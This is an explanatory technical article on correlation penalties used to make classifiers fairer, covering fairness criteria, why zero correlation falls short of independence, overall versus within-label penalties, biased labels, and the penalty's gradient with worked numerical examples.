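# Correlation penalties for fairness in classifier training, and what they miss when dependence is nonlinear

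## What a correlation penalty is

A correlation penalty is a term added to a classifier's training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The term grows with the strength of the correlation between the classifier's output and a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age. Training therefore aims for accurate predictions and an output that does not tend to rise or fall with the characteristic. Developers use the penalty when a classifier's decisions or mistakes harm one group more than another.

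*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a classifier in a live product that predicts whether an item breaks the product's policy. Human raters can score only a small share of the items, so the classifier estimates the average rating for the rest, and the service acts against every item whose estimate is above a fixed threshold. Among items that broke no rule, the service acted against those from one group of users 5.3 times as often as those from everyone else. For a second group, the ratio was 2.18.

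Beutel and colleagues left the threshold alone and changed the training objective:

minimise Σ L(yᵢ, rᵢ) + λ · |Corr(R, S)|

The sum is the ordinary prediction loss, in which L measures how far the model's output rᵢ for example i is from the label yᵢ. Corr(R, S) is the correlation between the output and group membership. The vertical bars take its absolute value, so a correlation of −0.3 is penalized as much as one of +0.3. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is zero or larger. In this case the researchers computed the correlation only over items that complied with the policy, because those were the items on which a mistake hurt someone.

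The weight λ sets how much correlation counts relative to prediction loss. Suppose one model has a prediction loss of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and a second has a loss of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.20. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.815 and 0.55, so the second model scores better. With λ = 0.05 they are about 0.44 and 0.46, so the first does. The ranking changes near λ = 0.08. Real training adjusts one model in many small steps instead of comparing two finished ones, but each step makes the same trade-off between loss and correlation.

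### Score, decision, label, attribute

Most classifiers produce a number first and a yes or no afterwards. The number is the score, R. The decision, D, comes from comparing the score with a threshold t:

D = 1 if R > t, and D = 0 otherwise

The score may be a probability between 0 and 1, or a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds and can be any real number. A probability of 0.8 is a logit of about 1.39. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) uses "score" for the probability and notes that some articles use it for the untransformed number. Both give the same decisions once the threshold is converted to match, but their correlations with group membership differ because the conversion is nonlinear.

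The true label, Y, is the outcome the classifier should predict, coded 0 or 1. In the Google case, it is set by comparing the raters' average with the policy threshold. The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic that decisions should not depend on in some specified way. S is 0 or 1 when there are two groups, but can take many values when it is age or income.

### Four fairness criteria

"Should not depend" can mean several things, and a hypothetical moderation classifier helps distinguish them. Here D = 1 means the platform removes a post, and Y = 1 means the post actually breaks the rules.

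| | Group S = 0 | Group S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 20 | 20 |
| of which the platform removes | 16 | 16 |
| Acceptable posts | 80 | 80 |
| of which the platform removes | 4 | 16 |

Demographic parity asks for the same rate of positive decisions in both groups, whatever the true labels:

P(D = 1 | S = 0) = P(D = 1 | S = 1)

The platform removes 20 posts in 100 from the first group and 32 in 100 from the second, so the classifier fails.

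Equal opportunity asks for the same true-positive rate, the share of real positives that the classifier marks as positive:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Sixteen of 20 is 80% in each group, so the classifier passes.

False-positive parity makes the same demand among the real negatives:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

The rates are 5% and 20%, so an acceptable post from the second group is four times as likely to be removed. Beutel and colleagues found this kind of gap.

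Equalized odds combines equal opportunity with false-positive parity:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The classifier fails, because it meets only one half.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the names equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their examples, Y = 1 is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, so the true-positive rate is the share of deserving applicants who get the loan. In moderation, Y = 1 is the bad outcome, and the deserving people are those with Y = 0. Beutel and colleagues therefore apply the same idea by comparing false-positive rates, and they call the result "equality of opportunity" although the formula is the one for false-positive parity.

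Other fairness terms are also used inconsistently. Charpentier's survey uses "equalized odds" for equal true-positive rates alone and "equality of opportunity" for equal true-positive and false-positive rates together, the reverse of the original usage. Other authors use "disparate impact" for a failure of demographic parity and "disparate mistreatment" for unequal error rates. An auditor who reads that a model satisfies one of these criteria should ask for the formula and which outcome counts as positive.

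### Covariance, correlation and independence

All four criteria concern decisions, whereas the penalty acts on the score. Independence links the two, and correlation is a rough proxy for it.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to lie above their averages together. With E for the average over the population,

Cov(R, S) = E[(R − E[R]) · (S − E[S])]

In an example with four acceptable posts, two from group 0 have scores (as probabilities) of 0.1 and 0.3, and two from group 1 have scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The average score is 0.35 and the average of S is 0.5. Multiplying each post's deviations from these two averages gives 0.125, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.125. The mean of these products, 0.075, is the covariance.

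That figure depends on the units. Orloff and Bloom, in *Covariance and Correlation*, a set of MIT course notes, give the rule: multiply one variable by a constant and the covariance grows by the same factor. Scores in percent would yield 7.5. The Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing by both standard deviations (sd), the usual measure of spread:

Corr(R, S) = Cov(R, S) / (sd(R) · sd(S))

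For the four posts, the correlation is 0.075 / (0.180 × 0.5), or about 0.83, in either unit. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only when one variable is an exact straight-line function of the other.

Independence is a much stronger condition. R and S are independent if, for every value r and every group s,

P(R ≤ r and S = s) = P(R ≤ r) · P(S = s)

If a score is independent of S, it has the same distribution in every group, with the same average, spread, and share of people above any threshold. It therefore gives demographic parity at every threshold, provided all groups share the threshold. For errors, Hardt and colleagues note that if the score is independent of the attribute among people with the same true label, every threshold gives equalized odds.

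If the score R and the attribute S are independent, their correlation is zero, because their covariance equals E[RS] − E[R]·E[S], and the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages. Zero correlation does not imply independence, however. Covariance averages the products of the two variables' deviations from their means, and positive and negative products can cancel while the score still carries plenty of information about the attribute. Driving the correlation to zero in training therefore meets a necessary condition for independence, but not a sufficient one.

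Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), who brought covariance into fair classification, state in *Fairness Constraints* that equal rates of positive decisions make the covariance between attribute and score approximately zero. They note in a footnote that the converse does not hold, and for that reason call covariance a "proxy". But equal rates don't guarantee a covariance near zero either. Suppose one group has scores of −1 and 1, the other has scores of −1 and 5, and the threshold is 0. Each group gets one positive decision out of two, but the average scores are 0 and 2, so the covariance is not zero. Independence between the score and the attribute does guarantee zero covariance, but it is a much stronger condition than equal rates at one threshold. A correlation penalty can therefore also penalize a model for a difference in scores that changes no decision.

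### Why train with a penalty at all

A more direct remedy for the invented classifier above is to raise the threshold for the second group until the platform removes 5% of that group's acceptable posts. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method of this kind. It applies attribute-dependent thresholds to the finished score, with some randomisation where exact equalized odds requires it, and doesn't change the training process.

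The drawback is that each person's group must be known when the decision is made. In the Google case, only a small number of users had volunteered their demographics, enough for training and measurement. In other cases the information may exist, but the law may restrict its use. Anti-discrimination law in many countries restricts disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision partly on the attribute itself, and Zafar and colleagues designed their method so that it doesn't use the attribute at decision time. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, use "attribute-aware" for when the attribute is available in both training and use, and "attribute-blind" for when it is available only in training.

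Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs does not solve the problem, because a model can reconstruct it from other features. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlated slightly with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such feature is a weak predictor of gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can predict it well. A penalty uses the attribute during training to measure and discourage this reconstruction. The finished model takes only the other features as input.

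A correlation penalty requires access to the training data and pipeline, which an outside auditor or a buyer of a finished model will usually lack. Where the attribute is available and lawful to use, separate thresholds for each group deserve serious consideration first. According to the textbook chapter, they are nearly optimal when the original score is already close to the best possible one.

Correlation penalties are used when the aim is equal decision rates because gradient descent cannot optimise those rates directly. Gradient descent improves a model by following the slope of the loss. A small change in the model's parameters moves every score slightly, but the decision rates stay the same unless some score crosses the threshold, so there is no slope to follow. Gradient-based training therefore needs a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the yes-or-no decision. The alternative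 is to search over the discrete decisions directly by mixed-integer programming, which Song and colleagues describe as computationally intensive and hard to scale. They call surrogate methods the dominant approach.

Their own objective has the same two parts, a prediction loss plus λ times a fairness term, but their fairness term rewards a score for predicting the attribute poorly. They ask when minimising such a surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimising the original objective, and find that the answer depends on how the two losses interact as well as on each loss separately. Their theory covers fairness terms that are sums over individual examples. A correlation is a ratio of averages over many examples, so the guarantees do not carry over to it directly.

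### Where the idea came from

Penalties for unfairness are older than the correlation version. In 2011 Kamishima and co-workers had already added a term against discrimination to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The covariance idea came in 2015, when Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, set a limit on training instead of adding a penalty. Their method minimises the prediction loss subject to

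−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · dᵢ ≤ c

where N is the number of training examples, s̄ is the average of the attribute, dᵢ is the signed distance of example i from the classifier's decision boundary, and c is a tolerance that the developer chooses. In logistic regression dᵢ is simply the logit. They wanted to satisfy the "80% rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. That ratio is awkward to optimise, for the reason just given. The covariance is convex in the parameters of the model, meaning that the optimisation has no false bottoms to get stuck in, and it adds little to the cost of training.

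Zafar and colleagues point out that the constraint can be written as a penalty in the objective, with its multiplier serving as λ.

The 2019 journal version extended the method from acceptance rates to error rates by computing covariances over misclassified examples. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solution is no longer guaranteed to be the best available trade-off between loss and covariance. On one artificial dataset of 4,000 points, an unconstrained classifier accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other, with 87% accuracy. A tight covariance limit brought the acceptance rates to 50% and 51% and lowered accuracy to 74%.

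Beutel and colleagues applied the idea to a neural network in production that same year. They had first tried adversarial training, in which an added part of the network learns to predict the attribute from the model's internal representation while the model learns to make that prediction difficult. This narrowed the false-positive gap but was hard to train reliably, and the correlation term did about as well and was easier to train. Their original goal was to match the whole distribution of scores between groups, for instance by lowering mutual information, a measure that is zero only under independence. They called the correlation "a simplified view" of this goal and wrote that minimising the term does not provably minimise the fairness metric.

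## Choosing between the overall correlation and the correlation within each true label

Beutel and colleagues left policy violations out of their correlation so that the penalty would target false positives. The correlation formula is the same for any set of examples, so a developer chooses the fairness criterion by choosing which examples to include.

Let C be the absolute correlation between score and attribute over all examples, C₁ the same quantity over examples with Y = 1, and C₀ the same quantity over examples with Y = 0.

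| Criterion | Examples in the correlation | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | all | λ · C |
| Equal opportunity | Y = 1 only | λ · C₁ |
| False-positive parity | Y = 0 only | λ · C₀ |
| Equalized odds | Y = 1 and Y = 0, separately | λ₁ · C₁ + λ₀ · C₀ |

The overall penalty uses the correlation across the whole population, while the within-label penalties use the correlation among people who share a true label. Each correlation covers the same people as the decision rates it stands in for, but a correlation of zero does not guarantee that those rates are equal across groups. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) covers both cases with one definition, which requires equal decision rates across groups within each event on a chosen list. This definition gives demographic parity if the only event is the whole population,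 and equalized odds if the events are "Y = 1" and "Y = 0".

Equalized odds sets a condition for each true label, so a penalty for it needs two terms, and a developer may care about one more than the other. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) gives each term its own weight. The terms use the gap between the two groups' average distances from the decision boundary, one among people with Y = 0 and the other among people with Y = 1. With two groups, this gap is proportional to the within-label covariance.

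Sometimes a penalty on the correlation within one true label also reduces the gap in error rates within the other. Zafar and colleagues tested their covariance limits on a linear classifier, using artificial data with equal-sized groups. In one dataset, the unconstrained classifier favoured positive decisions for one group, which had a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 12%. The other group's rates were 12% and 30%. Limiting only the false-positive covariance brought the false-positive rates to 23% and 21% and the false-negative rates to 26% and 27%. Accuracy fell from 79% to 76%.

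In another dataset, one group was harder to classify. Its false-positive rate was 30%, against 7% for the other group, and its false-negative rate was 26%, against 13%. Limiting only the false-positive gap widened the false-negative gap to 33% against 13%. Limiting only the false-negative gap raised the harder group's false-positive rate to 69%, against 5% for the other group. Limiting both nearly closed the gaps, but accuracy dropped from 81% to 58% because the classifier accepted almost everyone. A model with a more flexible boundary than a straight line might have found a better compromise. Still, a developer should measure both gaps and their signs before deciding that one term is enough.

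### When the groups have different base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1, which here is a desirable outcome such as repaying a loan. If base rates differ, the overall penalty and the within-label penalties push a classifier toward different predictions. For example, two groups of 100 people could have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, with a classifier whose true-positive rate is 0.8 and false-positive rate is 0.2 in both.

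| | Group S = 1 | Group S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People with Y = 1 | 60 | 30 |
| of whom the classifier selects | 48 | 24 |
| People with Y = 0 | 40 | 70 |
| of whom the classifier selects | 8 | 14 |
| Total selected | 56 | 38 |

Suppose the score is the decision itself, 0 or 1. Among people with Y = 1 both groups have an average score of 0.8, and among people with Y = 0 both have 0.2, so C₁ and C₀ are zero. Over everyone, the groups' average scores are 0.56 and 0.38, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.38) = 0.045. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.5 for the attribute and 0.499 for the score, gives a correlation of about 0.18. A within-label penalty is therefore zero for this classifier, while an overall penalty pushes training to change it.

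Suppose the developer equalizes selection at 0.56 and holds the true-positive rate at 0.8. The group with S = 0 must then satisfy

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × FPR = 0.56

which gives a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.32 / 0.7, or about 0.46. The classifier now selects 32 of that group's 70 negatives instead of 14. The overall correlation is zero, but the correlation among people with Y = 0 has gone from zero to about −0.26. Equalizing downwards, at 0.38, with the false-positive rate held at 0.2, cuts the true-positive rate of the other group from 0.8 to 0.5. Accuracy over both groups falls from 80% to 71% either way.

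Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the general rule. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same FPR, the gap between their selection rates is

(p₁ − p₀) · (TPR − FPR)

where p₁ and p₀ are the base rates. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier selects people without regard to their true label. Their own illustration has 8,000 hypothetical mortgage applicants, 6,000 experienced workers with a base rate of 33% and 2,000 young workers with a base rate of 10%. One classifier selects 30% of each group and has equal error rates, but only because it selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. Another has a true-positive rate of 70% in both groups and still selects 30% of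 each. Its false-positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones.

The overall penalty also works against accuracy. In the worked example, a perfect classifier would select 60% of one group and 30% of the other, giving an overall correlation of about 0.30, higher than the flawed classifier's 0.18. No classifier with equal selection rates can exceed 85% accuracy here. A classifier that selects a fraction q of each group misclassifies at least |0.6 − q| of one group and |0.3 − q| of the other, and these fractions add up to at least 0.3.

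The within-label term should also be computed only over people with the relevant label. An earlier version of Zafar and colleagues' method computed the false-positive covariance over the whole training set, counting everyone except the false positives as zero. The 2019 version uses only the people with Y = 0, because the earlier one would not fully remove the gap in false-positive rates when base rates differ. In the table, the classifier produces 8 false positives per 100 people in one group and 14 per 100 in the other, so a covariance over everyone would show a difference even though the false-positive rate is 20% in both. The average score and the average of S must be computed over the same subset.

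The two kinds of fairness term also treat individuals differently. Song and colleagues start from a known result, the best decision rule when the fairness term acts on decisions directly, which is the goal that a correlation approximates. They credit it to Menon and Williamson (2018) and two papers from 2026. Let η be the probability, given a person's features, that Y = 1, and let α be the usual cut-off. Let g be the probability, given the same features, that the person belongs to the group that the classifier favours, and ḡ a fixed reference level for that probability. For demographic parity without access to the attribute, the rule is to select the person if

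η − α − λ · (g − ḡ) > 0

For equal opportunity it is

η − α − (λ/π) · η · (g₁ − ḡ) > 0

where π is the share of people with Y = 1, and g₁ is the probability of belonging to the favoured group given the features and Y = 1. With λ = 0.2, π = 0.45 and a group probability 0.4 above the reference level, the first rule takes 0.08 off everyone's margin. The second takes off 0.018 if η is 0.1 and 0.16 if η is 0.9. The term for equal opportunity covers only true positives, so it hardly affects people who are very unlikely to be one.

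Overall penalties narrow selection gaps on real data. The Adult dataset records whether each of 45,222 people earns more than $50,000 a year. Zafar and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on it, which predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) reports results for an overall covariance penalty on the same data. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 reduced the gap in positive predictions by 41%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for logistic regression and by 0.9 for a smoothed support vector machine, another linear classifier. The size of the gap alone does not show how much of it comes from the recorded incomes and how much from the model.

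### Why one partial correlation is not enough

Statisticians have a standard tool for measuring the link between two variables while "controlling for" a third. It is the partial correlation, and here it would be

ρ(R, S given Y) = [ρ(R,S) − ρ(R,Y) · ρ(S,Y)] / [√(1 − ρ(R,Y)²) · √(1 − ρ(S,Y)²)]

where ρ stands for an ordinary correlation. Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, proposed it as a fairness measure for predicting continuous quantities and likened it to equal opportunity. A single number that removes the effect of the label looks like a convenient replacement for C₁ and C₀.

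It does remove the effect of base rates. In covariances, the numerator is proportional to

Cov(R,S) − Cov(R,Y) · Cov(S,Y) / Var(Y)

and for the worked example this is 0.045 − 0.1485 × 0.075 / 0.2475 = 0. The entire overall covariance came from the difference in base rates.

The trouble comes from what is left after the subtraction. When Y has only two values, the expression equals

P(Y = 1) · Cov(R, S among Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) · Cov(R, S among Y = 0)

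which is a weighted average of the two within-label covariances, and a positive one can cancel a negative one.

Suppose both groups are the same size and have a base rate of 0.5. The classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 for S = 1, and rates of 0.7 and 0.3 for S = 0. The covariance is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.05 among people with Y = 1 and 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.05 among people with Y = 0. These average to zero, so the partial correlation is zero. The overall correlation is also zero, because the classifier selects half of each group. But the classifier is wrong about 10% of people with S = 1 and 30% of people with S = 0, and C₁ and C₀ are both 0.25.

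This pattern appears whenever a classifier has both a lower true-positive rate and a higher false-positive rate for one group, as in the second of Zafar and colleagues' datasets above. The unconstrained classifier's gaps there were 13 points in true-positive rate and 23 points, in the opposite direction, in false-positive rate, so they average to only 5 points. Taking the absolute value of each within-label correlation before adding them, as in the table at the start of the section, prevents this cancellation.

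*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) explains that equalized odds implies that both within-label covariances are zero, which in turn implies a zero partial correlation. The reverse implications don't generally hold. The paper calls the weakest condition, zero partial correlation, "equalized correlations". For linear predictors, this condition is equivalent to equalized odds if the features, attribute and label are jointly Gaussian (they follow a multivariate bell curve), but a label of 0 or 1 can't meet that assumption. The paper relaxes equalized odds for computational reasons. Under a standard hardness assumption, finding a nearly optimal linear classifier whose decisions satisfy equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas equalized correlations adds only one linear constraint. With a binary label, this is a weak argument for using the partial correlation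 instead of two separate terms. Each within-label covariance of a linear score is also linear in the model's parameters, so the stricter condition needs only one more constraint. The partial correlation makes more sense in Du and colleagues' setting, where Y is continuous and the data can't be split into two label groups.

### Conditioning on more than the label

Two examples with the same true label may not be equally easy to classify. Beutel and colleagues found this in their policy classifier. Among compliant items, those from the sensitive group more often had an average human rating close to the policy threshold, which suggests that the raters were unsure about them. The model's false-positive rate also rose with the average rating, so part of the gap in false-positive rates came from the different mix of items in each group.

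In a hypothetical example, a model wrongly flags 2% of clear-cut acceptable items and 20% of borderline ones, whichever group they come from. If 10% of one group's acceptable items are borderline and 40% of the other's are, the groups' false-positive rates are 3.8% and 9.2%, even though the model treats items of equal difficulty alike.

Beutel and colleagues' answer was a metric they call conditional equality. It compares false-positive rates between groups separately for each value a of some feature A, and then combines the differences:

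Gap = Σₐ pₐ · [FPR(S = 1, A = a) − FPR(S = 0, A = a)]

The weights pₐ add up to 1. They can be equal, which the researchers consider a good default, or they can follow the mix of items in one group, so that the result reflects what that group's users experience. If the gap is 1 point on clear-cut items and 10 points on borderline ones, equal weights give 5.5 points, while weights from a group with 10% borderline items give 1.9. The differences are signed, so opposite gaps at two values of A can cancel, as they do in the partial correlation. An auditor should look at each difference as well as the sum.

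Choosing A, the variable to condition on, is harder than choosing the weights. Beutel and colleagues considered conditioning on the use case, meaning the purpose an item serves. Error rates could then differ between use cases as long as groups fared equally within each one, so the metric would not show the harm to a group that prefers a use case the model handles badly. They instead chose the average human rating as a measure of how difficult an item is, reasoning that a model's mistake is understandable where people are also uncertain. In their data, the rating explained only part of the gap.

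The same question arises for decisions. Charpentier describes conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share the values of "legitimate" features, so the metric depends on a judgement about which features are legitimate. Researchers studying reoffending prediction have conditioned on the number of prior convictions, which is reasonable if convictions reflect conduct. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, conditioning on convictions hides part of the unfairness that the metric is meant to detect.

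Beutel and colleagues used the ratings to refine the metric, but their training penalty still pooled all compliant items. In the invented example above, that penalty would be positive even though the conditional gap is zero, because the group with more borderline items would usually have a higher average score. A developer who accepts the conditional metric can instead compute the correlation within each band of ratings, although each further split leaves fewer examples per estimate.

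### Whether the labels can be trusted

The strongest argument for a within-label penalty is that it does not penalize a perfect classifier. This argument depends on the labels being correct. Zafar and colleagues recommend error-rate criteria where the true outcome for each case is available, because requiring equal selection rates then risks discriminating against qualified candidates. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court found a practice of this kind unlawful.

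Suppose the labels are biased in the earlier example, where the groups have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3. In each group of 100, 60 people are actually qualified, but past assessors marked half of the qualified people with S = 0 as unqualified. The original classifier selects 80% of people with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative one. If it selects the wrongly marked people at the same rate as the other negatives, then in the S = 0 group it selects 24 of the 30 qualified people with correct labels and 6 of the 30 with wrong ones. Both within-label correlations are still zero, but the real true-positive rate is 50% for the S = 0 group and 80% for the other.

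Wrong labels could explain much of the adjusted classifier's false-positive rate of 0.46. The 56 people it selects from the group with S = 0 could be 48 of the 60 who are qualified and 8 of the 40 who are not, which are the same real error rates as in the other group. Half of those 48 would be wrongly labelled as unqualified, and together with the 8 they would make up the 32 apparent false positives. Whether the classifier favours this group or treats both groups equally depends on whether the labels are correct, which the scores and labels alone cannot show. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) calls this a conundrum, because choosing the right metric for a dataset requires already knowing how the data are biased.

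*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) summarizes how legal scholars describe this distinction. "Bias preserving" metrics use past performance as the benchmark and require equal error rates, while "bias transforming" metrics do not treat existing bias as a neutral starting point. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) reports the argument that European non-discrimination law calls for bias transforming metrics to the extent that it aims at substantive equality. It also lists cases where bias preserving metrics are sufficient, including when labels are known exactly, when there is no historic bias, and when the law accepts the disparities as justified.

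An overall penalty partly avoids the problem because its formula contains no label. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) examined how far several fairness metrics can shift when the data contain biases such as a poor proxy for the true outcome. Demographic parity was the most robust to measurement errors. This robustness follows largely from the metric's definition and is not evidence that equal selection is the right target. The prediction loss also still uses the biased labels, so an overall penalty can raise the number of people selected from a group while the model still ranks them by the old assessors' standards.

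Beutel and colleagues assumed that their raters were unbiased and said that this was difficult to check. If raters too readily marked one group's acceptable items as violations, those items would have Y = 1 and drop out of the correlation over Y = 0, so the penalty would not account for the users whom the raters had wronged.

A label that records an event, such as whether a loan was repaid, is less open to an assessor's prejudice, but it may be missing. A bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Du and colleagues make the same point about college admissions, where a university sees later achievement only for the students it admitted. A model that is fair among those students may be unfair to the next round of applicants. A within-label penalty can use only people with a label, whereas an overall penalty can also include refused applicants because it needs only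 their scores and the attribute.

Official bodies often work with unlabelled cases and so tend towards demographic parity. When an organisation uses profiling to pick people for investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for a comparison of each group's share of those picked with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is equivalent to demographic parity, and they recommend examining the base rates before relying on the result. Without labels for people who were not investigated, those base rates have to come from another source, such as a random sample of cases that the organisation investigates regardless of the profile.

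## Writing the penalty and its gradient

With two groups, the correlation between a score and a sensitive attribute reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let p be the share of the examples in the penalty with S = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of the groups S = 1 and S = 0. The average score over both groups is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The average of the product RS is p·m₁, because S is 0 for everyone in the second group. Hence

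Cov(R, S) = E[RS] − E[R]·E[S] = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

The standard deviation of S is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it and by the standard deviation of the scores gives

Corr(R, S) = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / sd(R)

With two groups, the correlation penalty is therefore a scaled gap in average scores, and it depends on the scores only through that gap and their overall spread. With three or more groups, this identity fails, and the penalty's value depends on the numbers used to code the groups.

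In an example batch of eight, group 1 has probability scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and group 0 has 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, a gap of 0.30. Half the batch is in each group, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The squared deviations from the overall average of 0.5 have a mean of 0.0425, so the standard deviation is 0.206 and the correlation is 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.206, or about 0.73.

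The factors containing p matter when one group is small. Song and colleagues apply their method to 150,000 credit records split by age at 25, and only 1.4% of the borrowers are under 25. Here p(1 − p) is 0.0136 instead of 0.25, and its square root is 0.117 instead of 0.5. The same gap of 0.30 would give a covariance 18 times smaller than in the batch above and, for the same spread of scores, a correlation about 4 times smaller. A penalty weight that works on balanced groups may have almost no effect on such data. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) recovers the gap.

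### A misprint to avoid

Beutel and colleagues print the numerator of their correlation as a product of two sums, one over the scores and one over the group codes, and the conference copy of their paper has the same formula. Taken literally, it does not give a correlation. If each sum runs over deviations from the average, both sums are zero for any model, so the penalty has no effect and training shows no error message. If the average is instead subtracted once, after summing, the batch above gives (4 − 0.5) × (4 − 0.5) / (0.206 × 0.5), which is about 119, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

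The standard numerator multiplies the two deviations for each example first and then averages the products:

Cov(R, S) = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄)

where n is the number of examples. The factor 1/n is also missing from the printed version. Leaving it out while averaging in the standard deviations makes the result n times too large, 5.8 for the batch, and ties the effective penalty weight to the batch size. The gap in false-positive rates narrowed in the Google experiments, so the code there presumably computed the standard quantity.

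Only one of the two variables needs centring. The deviations sᵢ − s̄ add up to zero, so subtracting r̄ from the scores doesn't change the covariance, and Zafar and colleagues leave it out of their constraint for this reason. This works only if s̄ is the average over the same examples. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the full dataset, the developer oversamples it to half of each batch, and the code still subtracts 0.1. The "covariance" for the eight examples is then 0.275 instead of 0.075, and most of it comes from the average score.

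### The gradient for one score

Training needs to know how the correlation changes when one score rRᵢ moves slightly. Write ρ for the correlation. Two pieces of it depend on the score:

∂Cov/∂rᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / n

∂sd(R)/∂rᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (n · sd(R))

The quotient rule combines them:

∂ρ/∂rᵢ = (1 / (n · sd(R))) · (z_S − ρ · z_R)

Here z_S and z_R are that example's attribute and score, each standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In *B2P-Corr*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for models trained to correlate highly with their target. A fairness penalty uses it with the opposite sign.

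The first term, z_S, is the same for everyone in a group. It lowers scores in the group with the higher average and raises them in the other. The second term depends on the person's own score. It comes from the correlation's denominator, which grows as the scores spread out and so also lowers the correlation.

In the batch, z_S is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, and 1 / (n · sd(R)) is 0.606. In the table, a gradient step subtracts the penalty's gradient times a step size of 0.1 directly from the scores, leaving out the prediction loss.

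| Group | Score | z_R | Gradient | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.46 | −0.036 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.178 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.392 | 0.561 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.606 | 0.439 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.820 | 0.682 |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.49 | −0.392 | 0.439 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.46 | 0.036 | 0.196 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.46 | 0.036 | 0.196 |

The gap in averages falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and the correlation from 0.73 to 0.58. The score of 0.6 in group 0, the group with the lower average, changes the most. It is above its group's average, and raising it narrows the gap without adding much spread.

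The highest score in group 1 goes up and the two lowest scores in group 0 go down. These changes widen the gap between the groups, but they also increase the spread enough to lower the correlation. In this batch, the same is true for any group 1 score above 0.783 and any group 0 score below 0.217. The standard deviation rises from 0.206 to 0.210, so a small part of the fall in correlation comes from spreading the scores rather than bringing the groups together.

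The step reduces the correlation by a fifth but changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Before and after the step, the classifier selects three of the four examples in group 1 and one of the four in group 0.

A real model cannot move each score separately, because the gradient passes through the scores to the model's parameters, and people with the same features get the same score. If the two examples at 0.6 had identical features, their gradients of 0.392 and −0.820 would add up to −0.428, and both scores would rise, including the one in the favoured group.

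For a linear model, the effect on the parameters is easy to write down. If the logit is w·x + b, with weights w and features x, the covariance with the attribute is

p(1 − p) · w · (x̄₁ − x̄₀)

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the groups' average features. Suppose the groups differ by 0.5 on the first feature and by −1 on the second. The weights (2, 1) then give a covariance of exactly zero, because 2 × 0.5 and 1 × (−1) cancel.

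### What shifting and rescaling do

Multiplying every score by a positive constant b changes the covariance but not the correlation. Adding a constant a changes neither, because deviations from the average stay the same. The scores a + bR therefore have the same correlation with S as R does. A negative b would flip the sign of the correlation.

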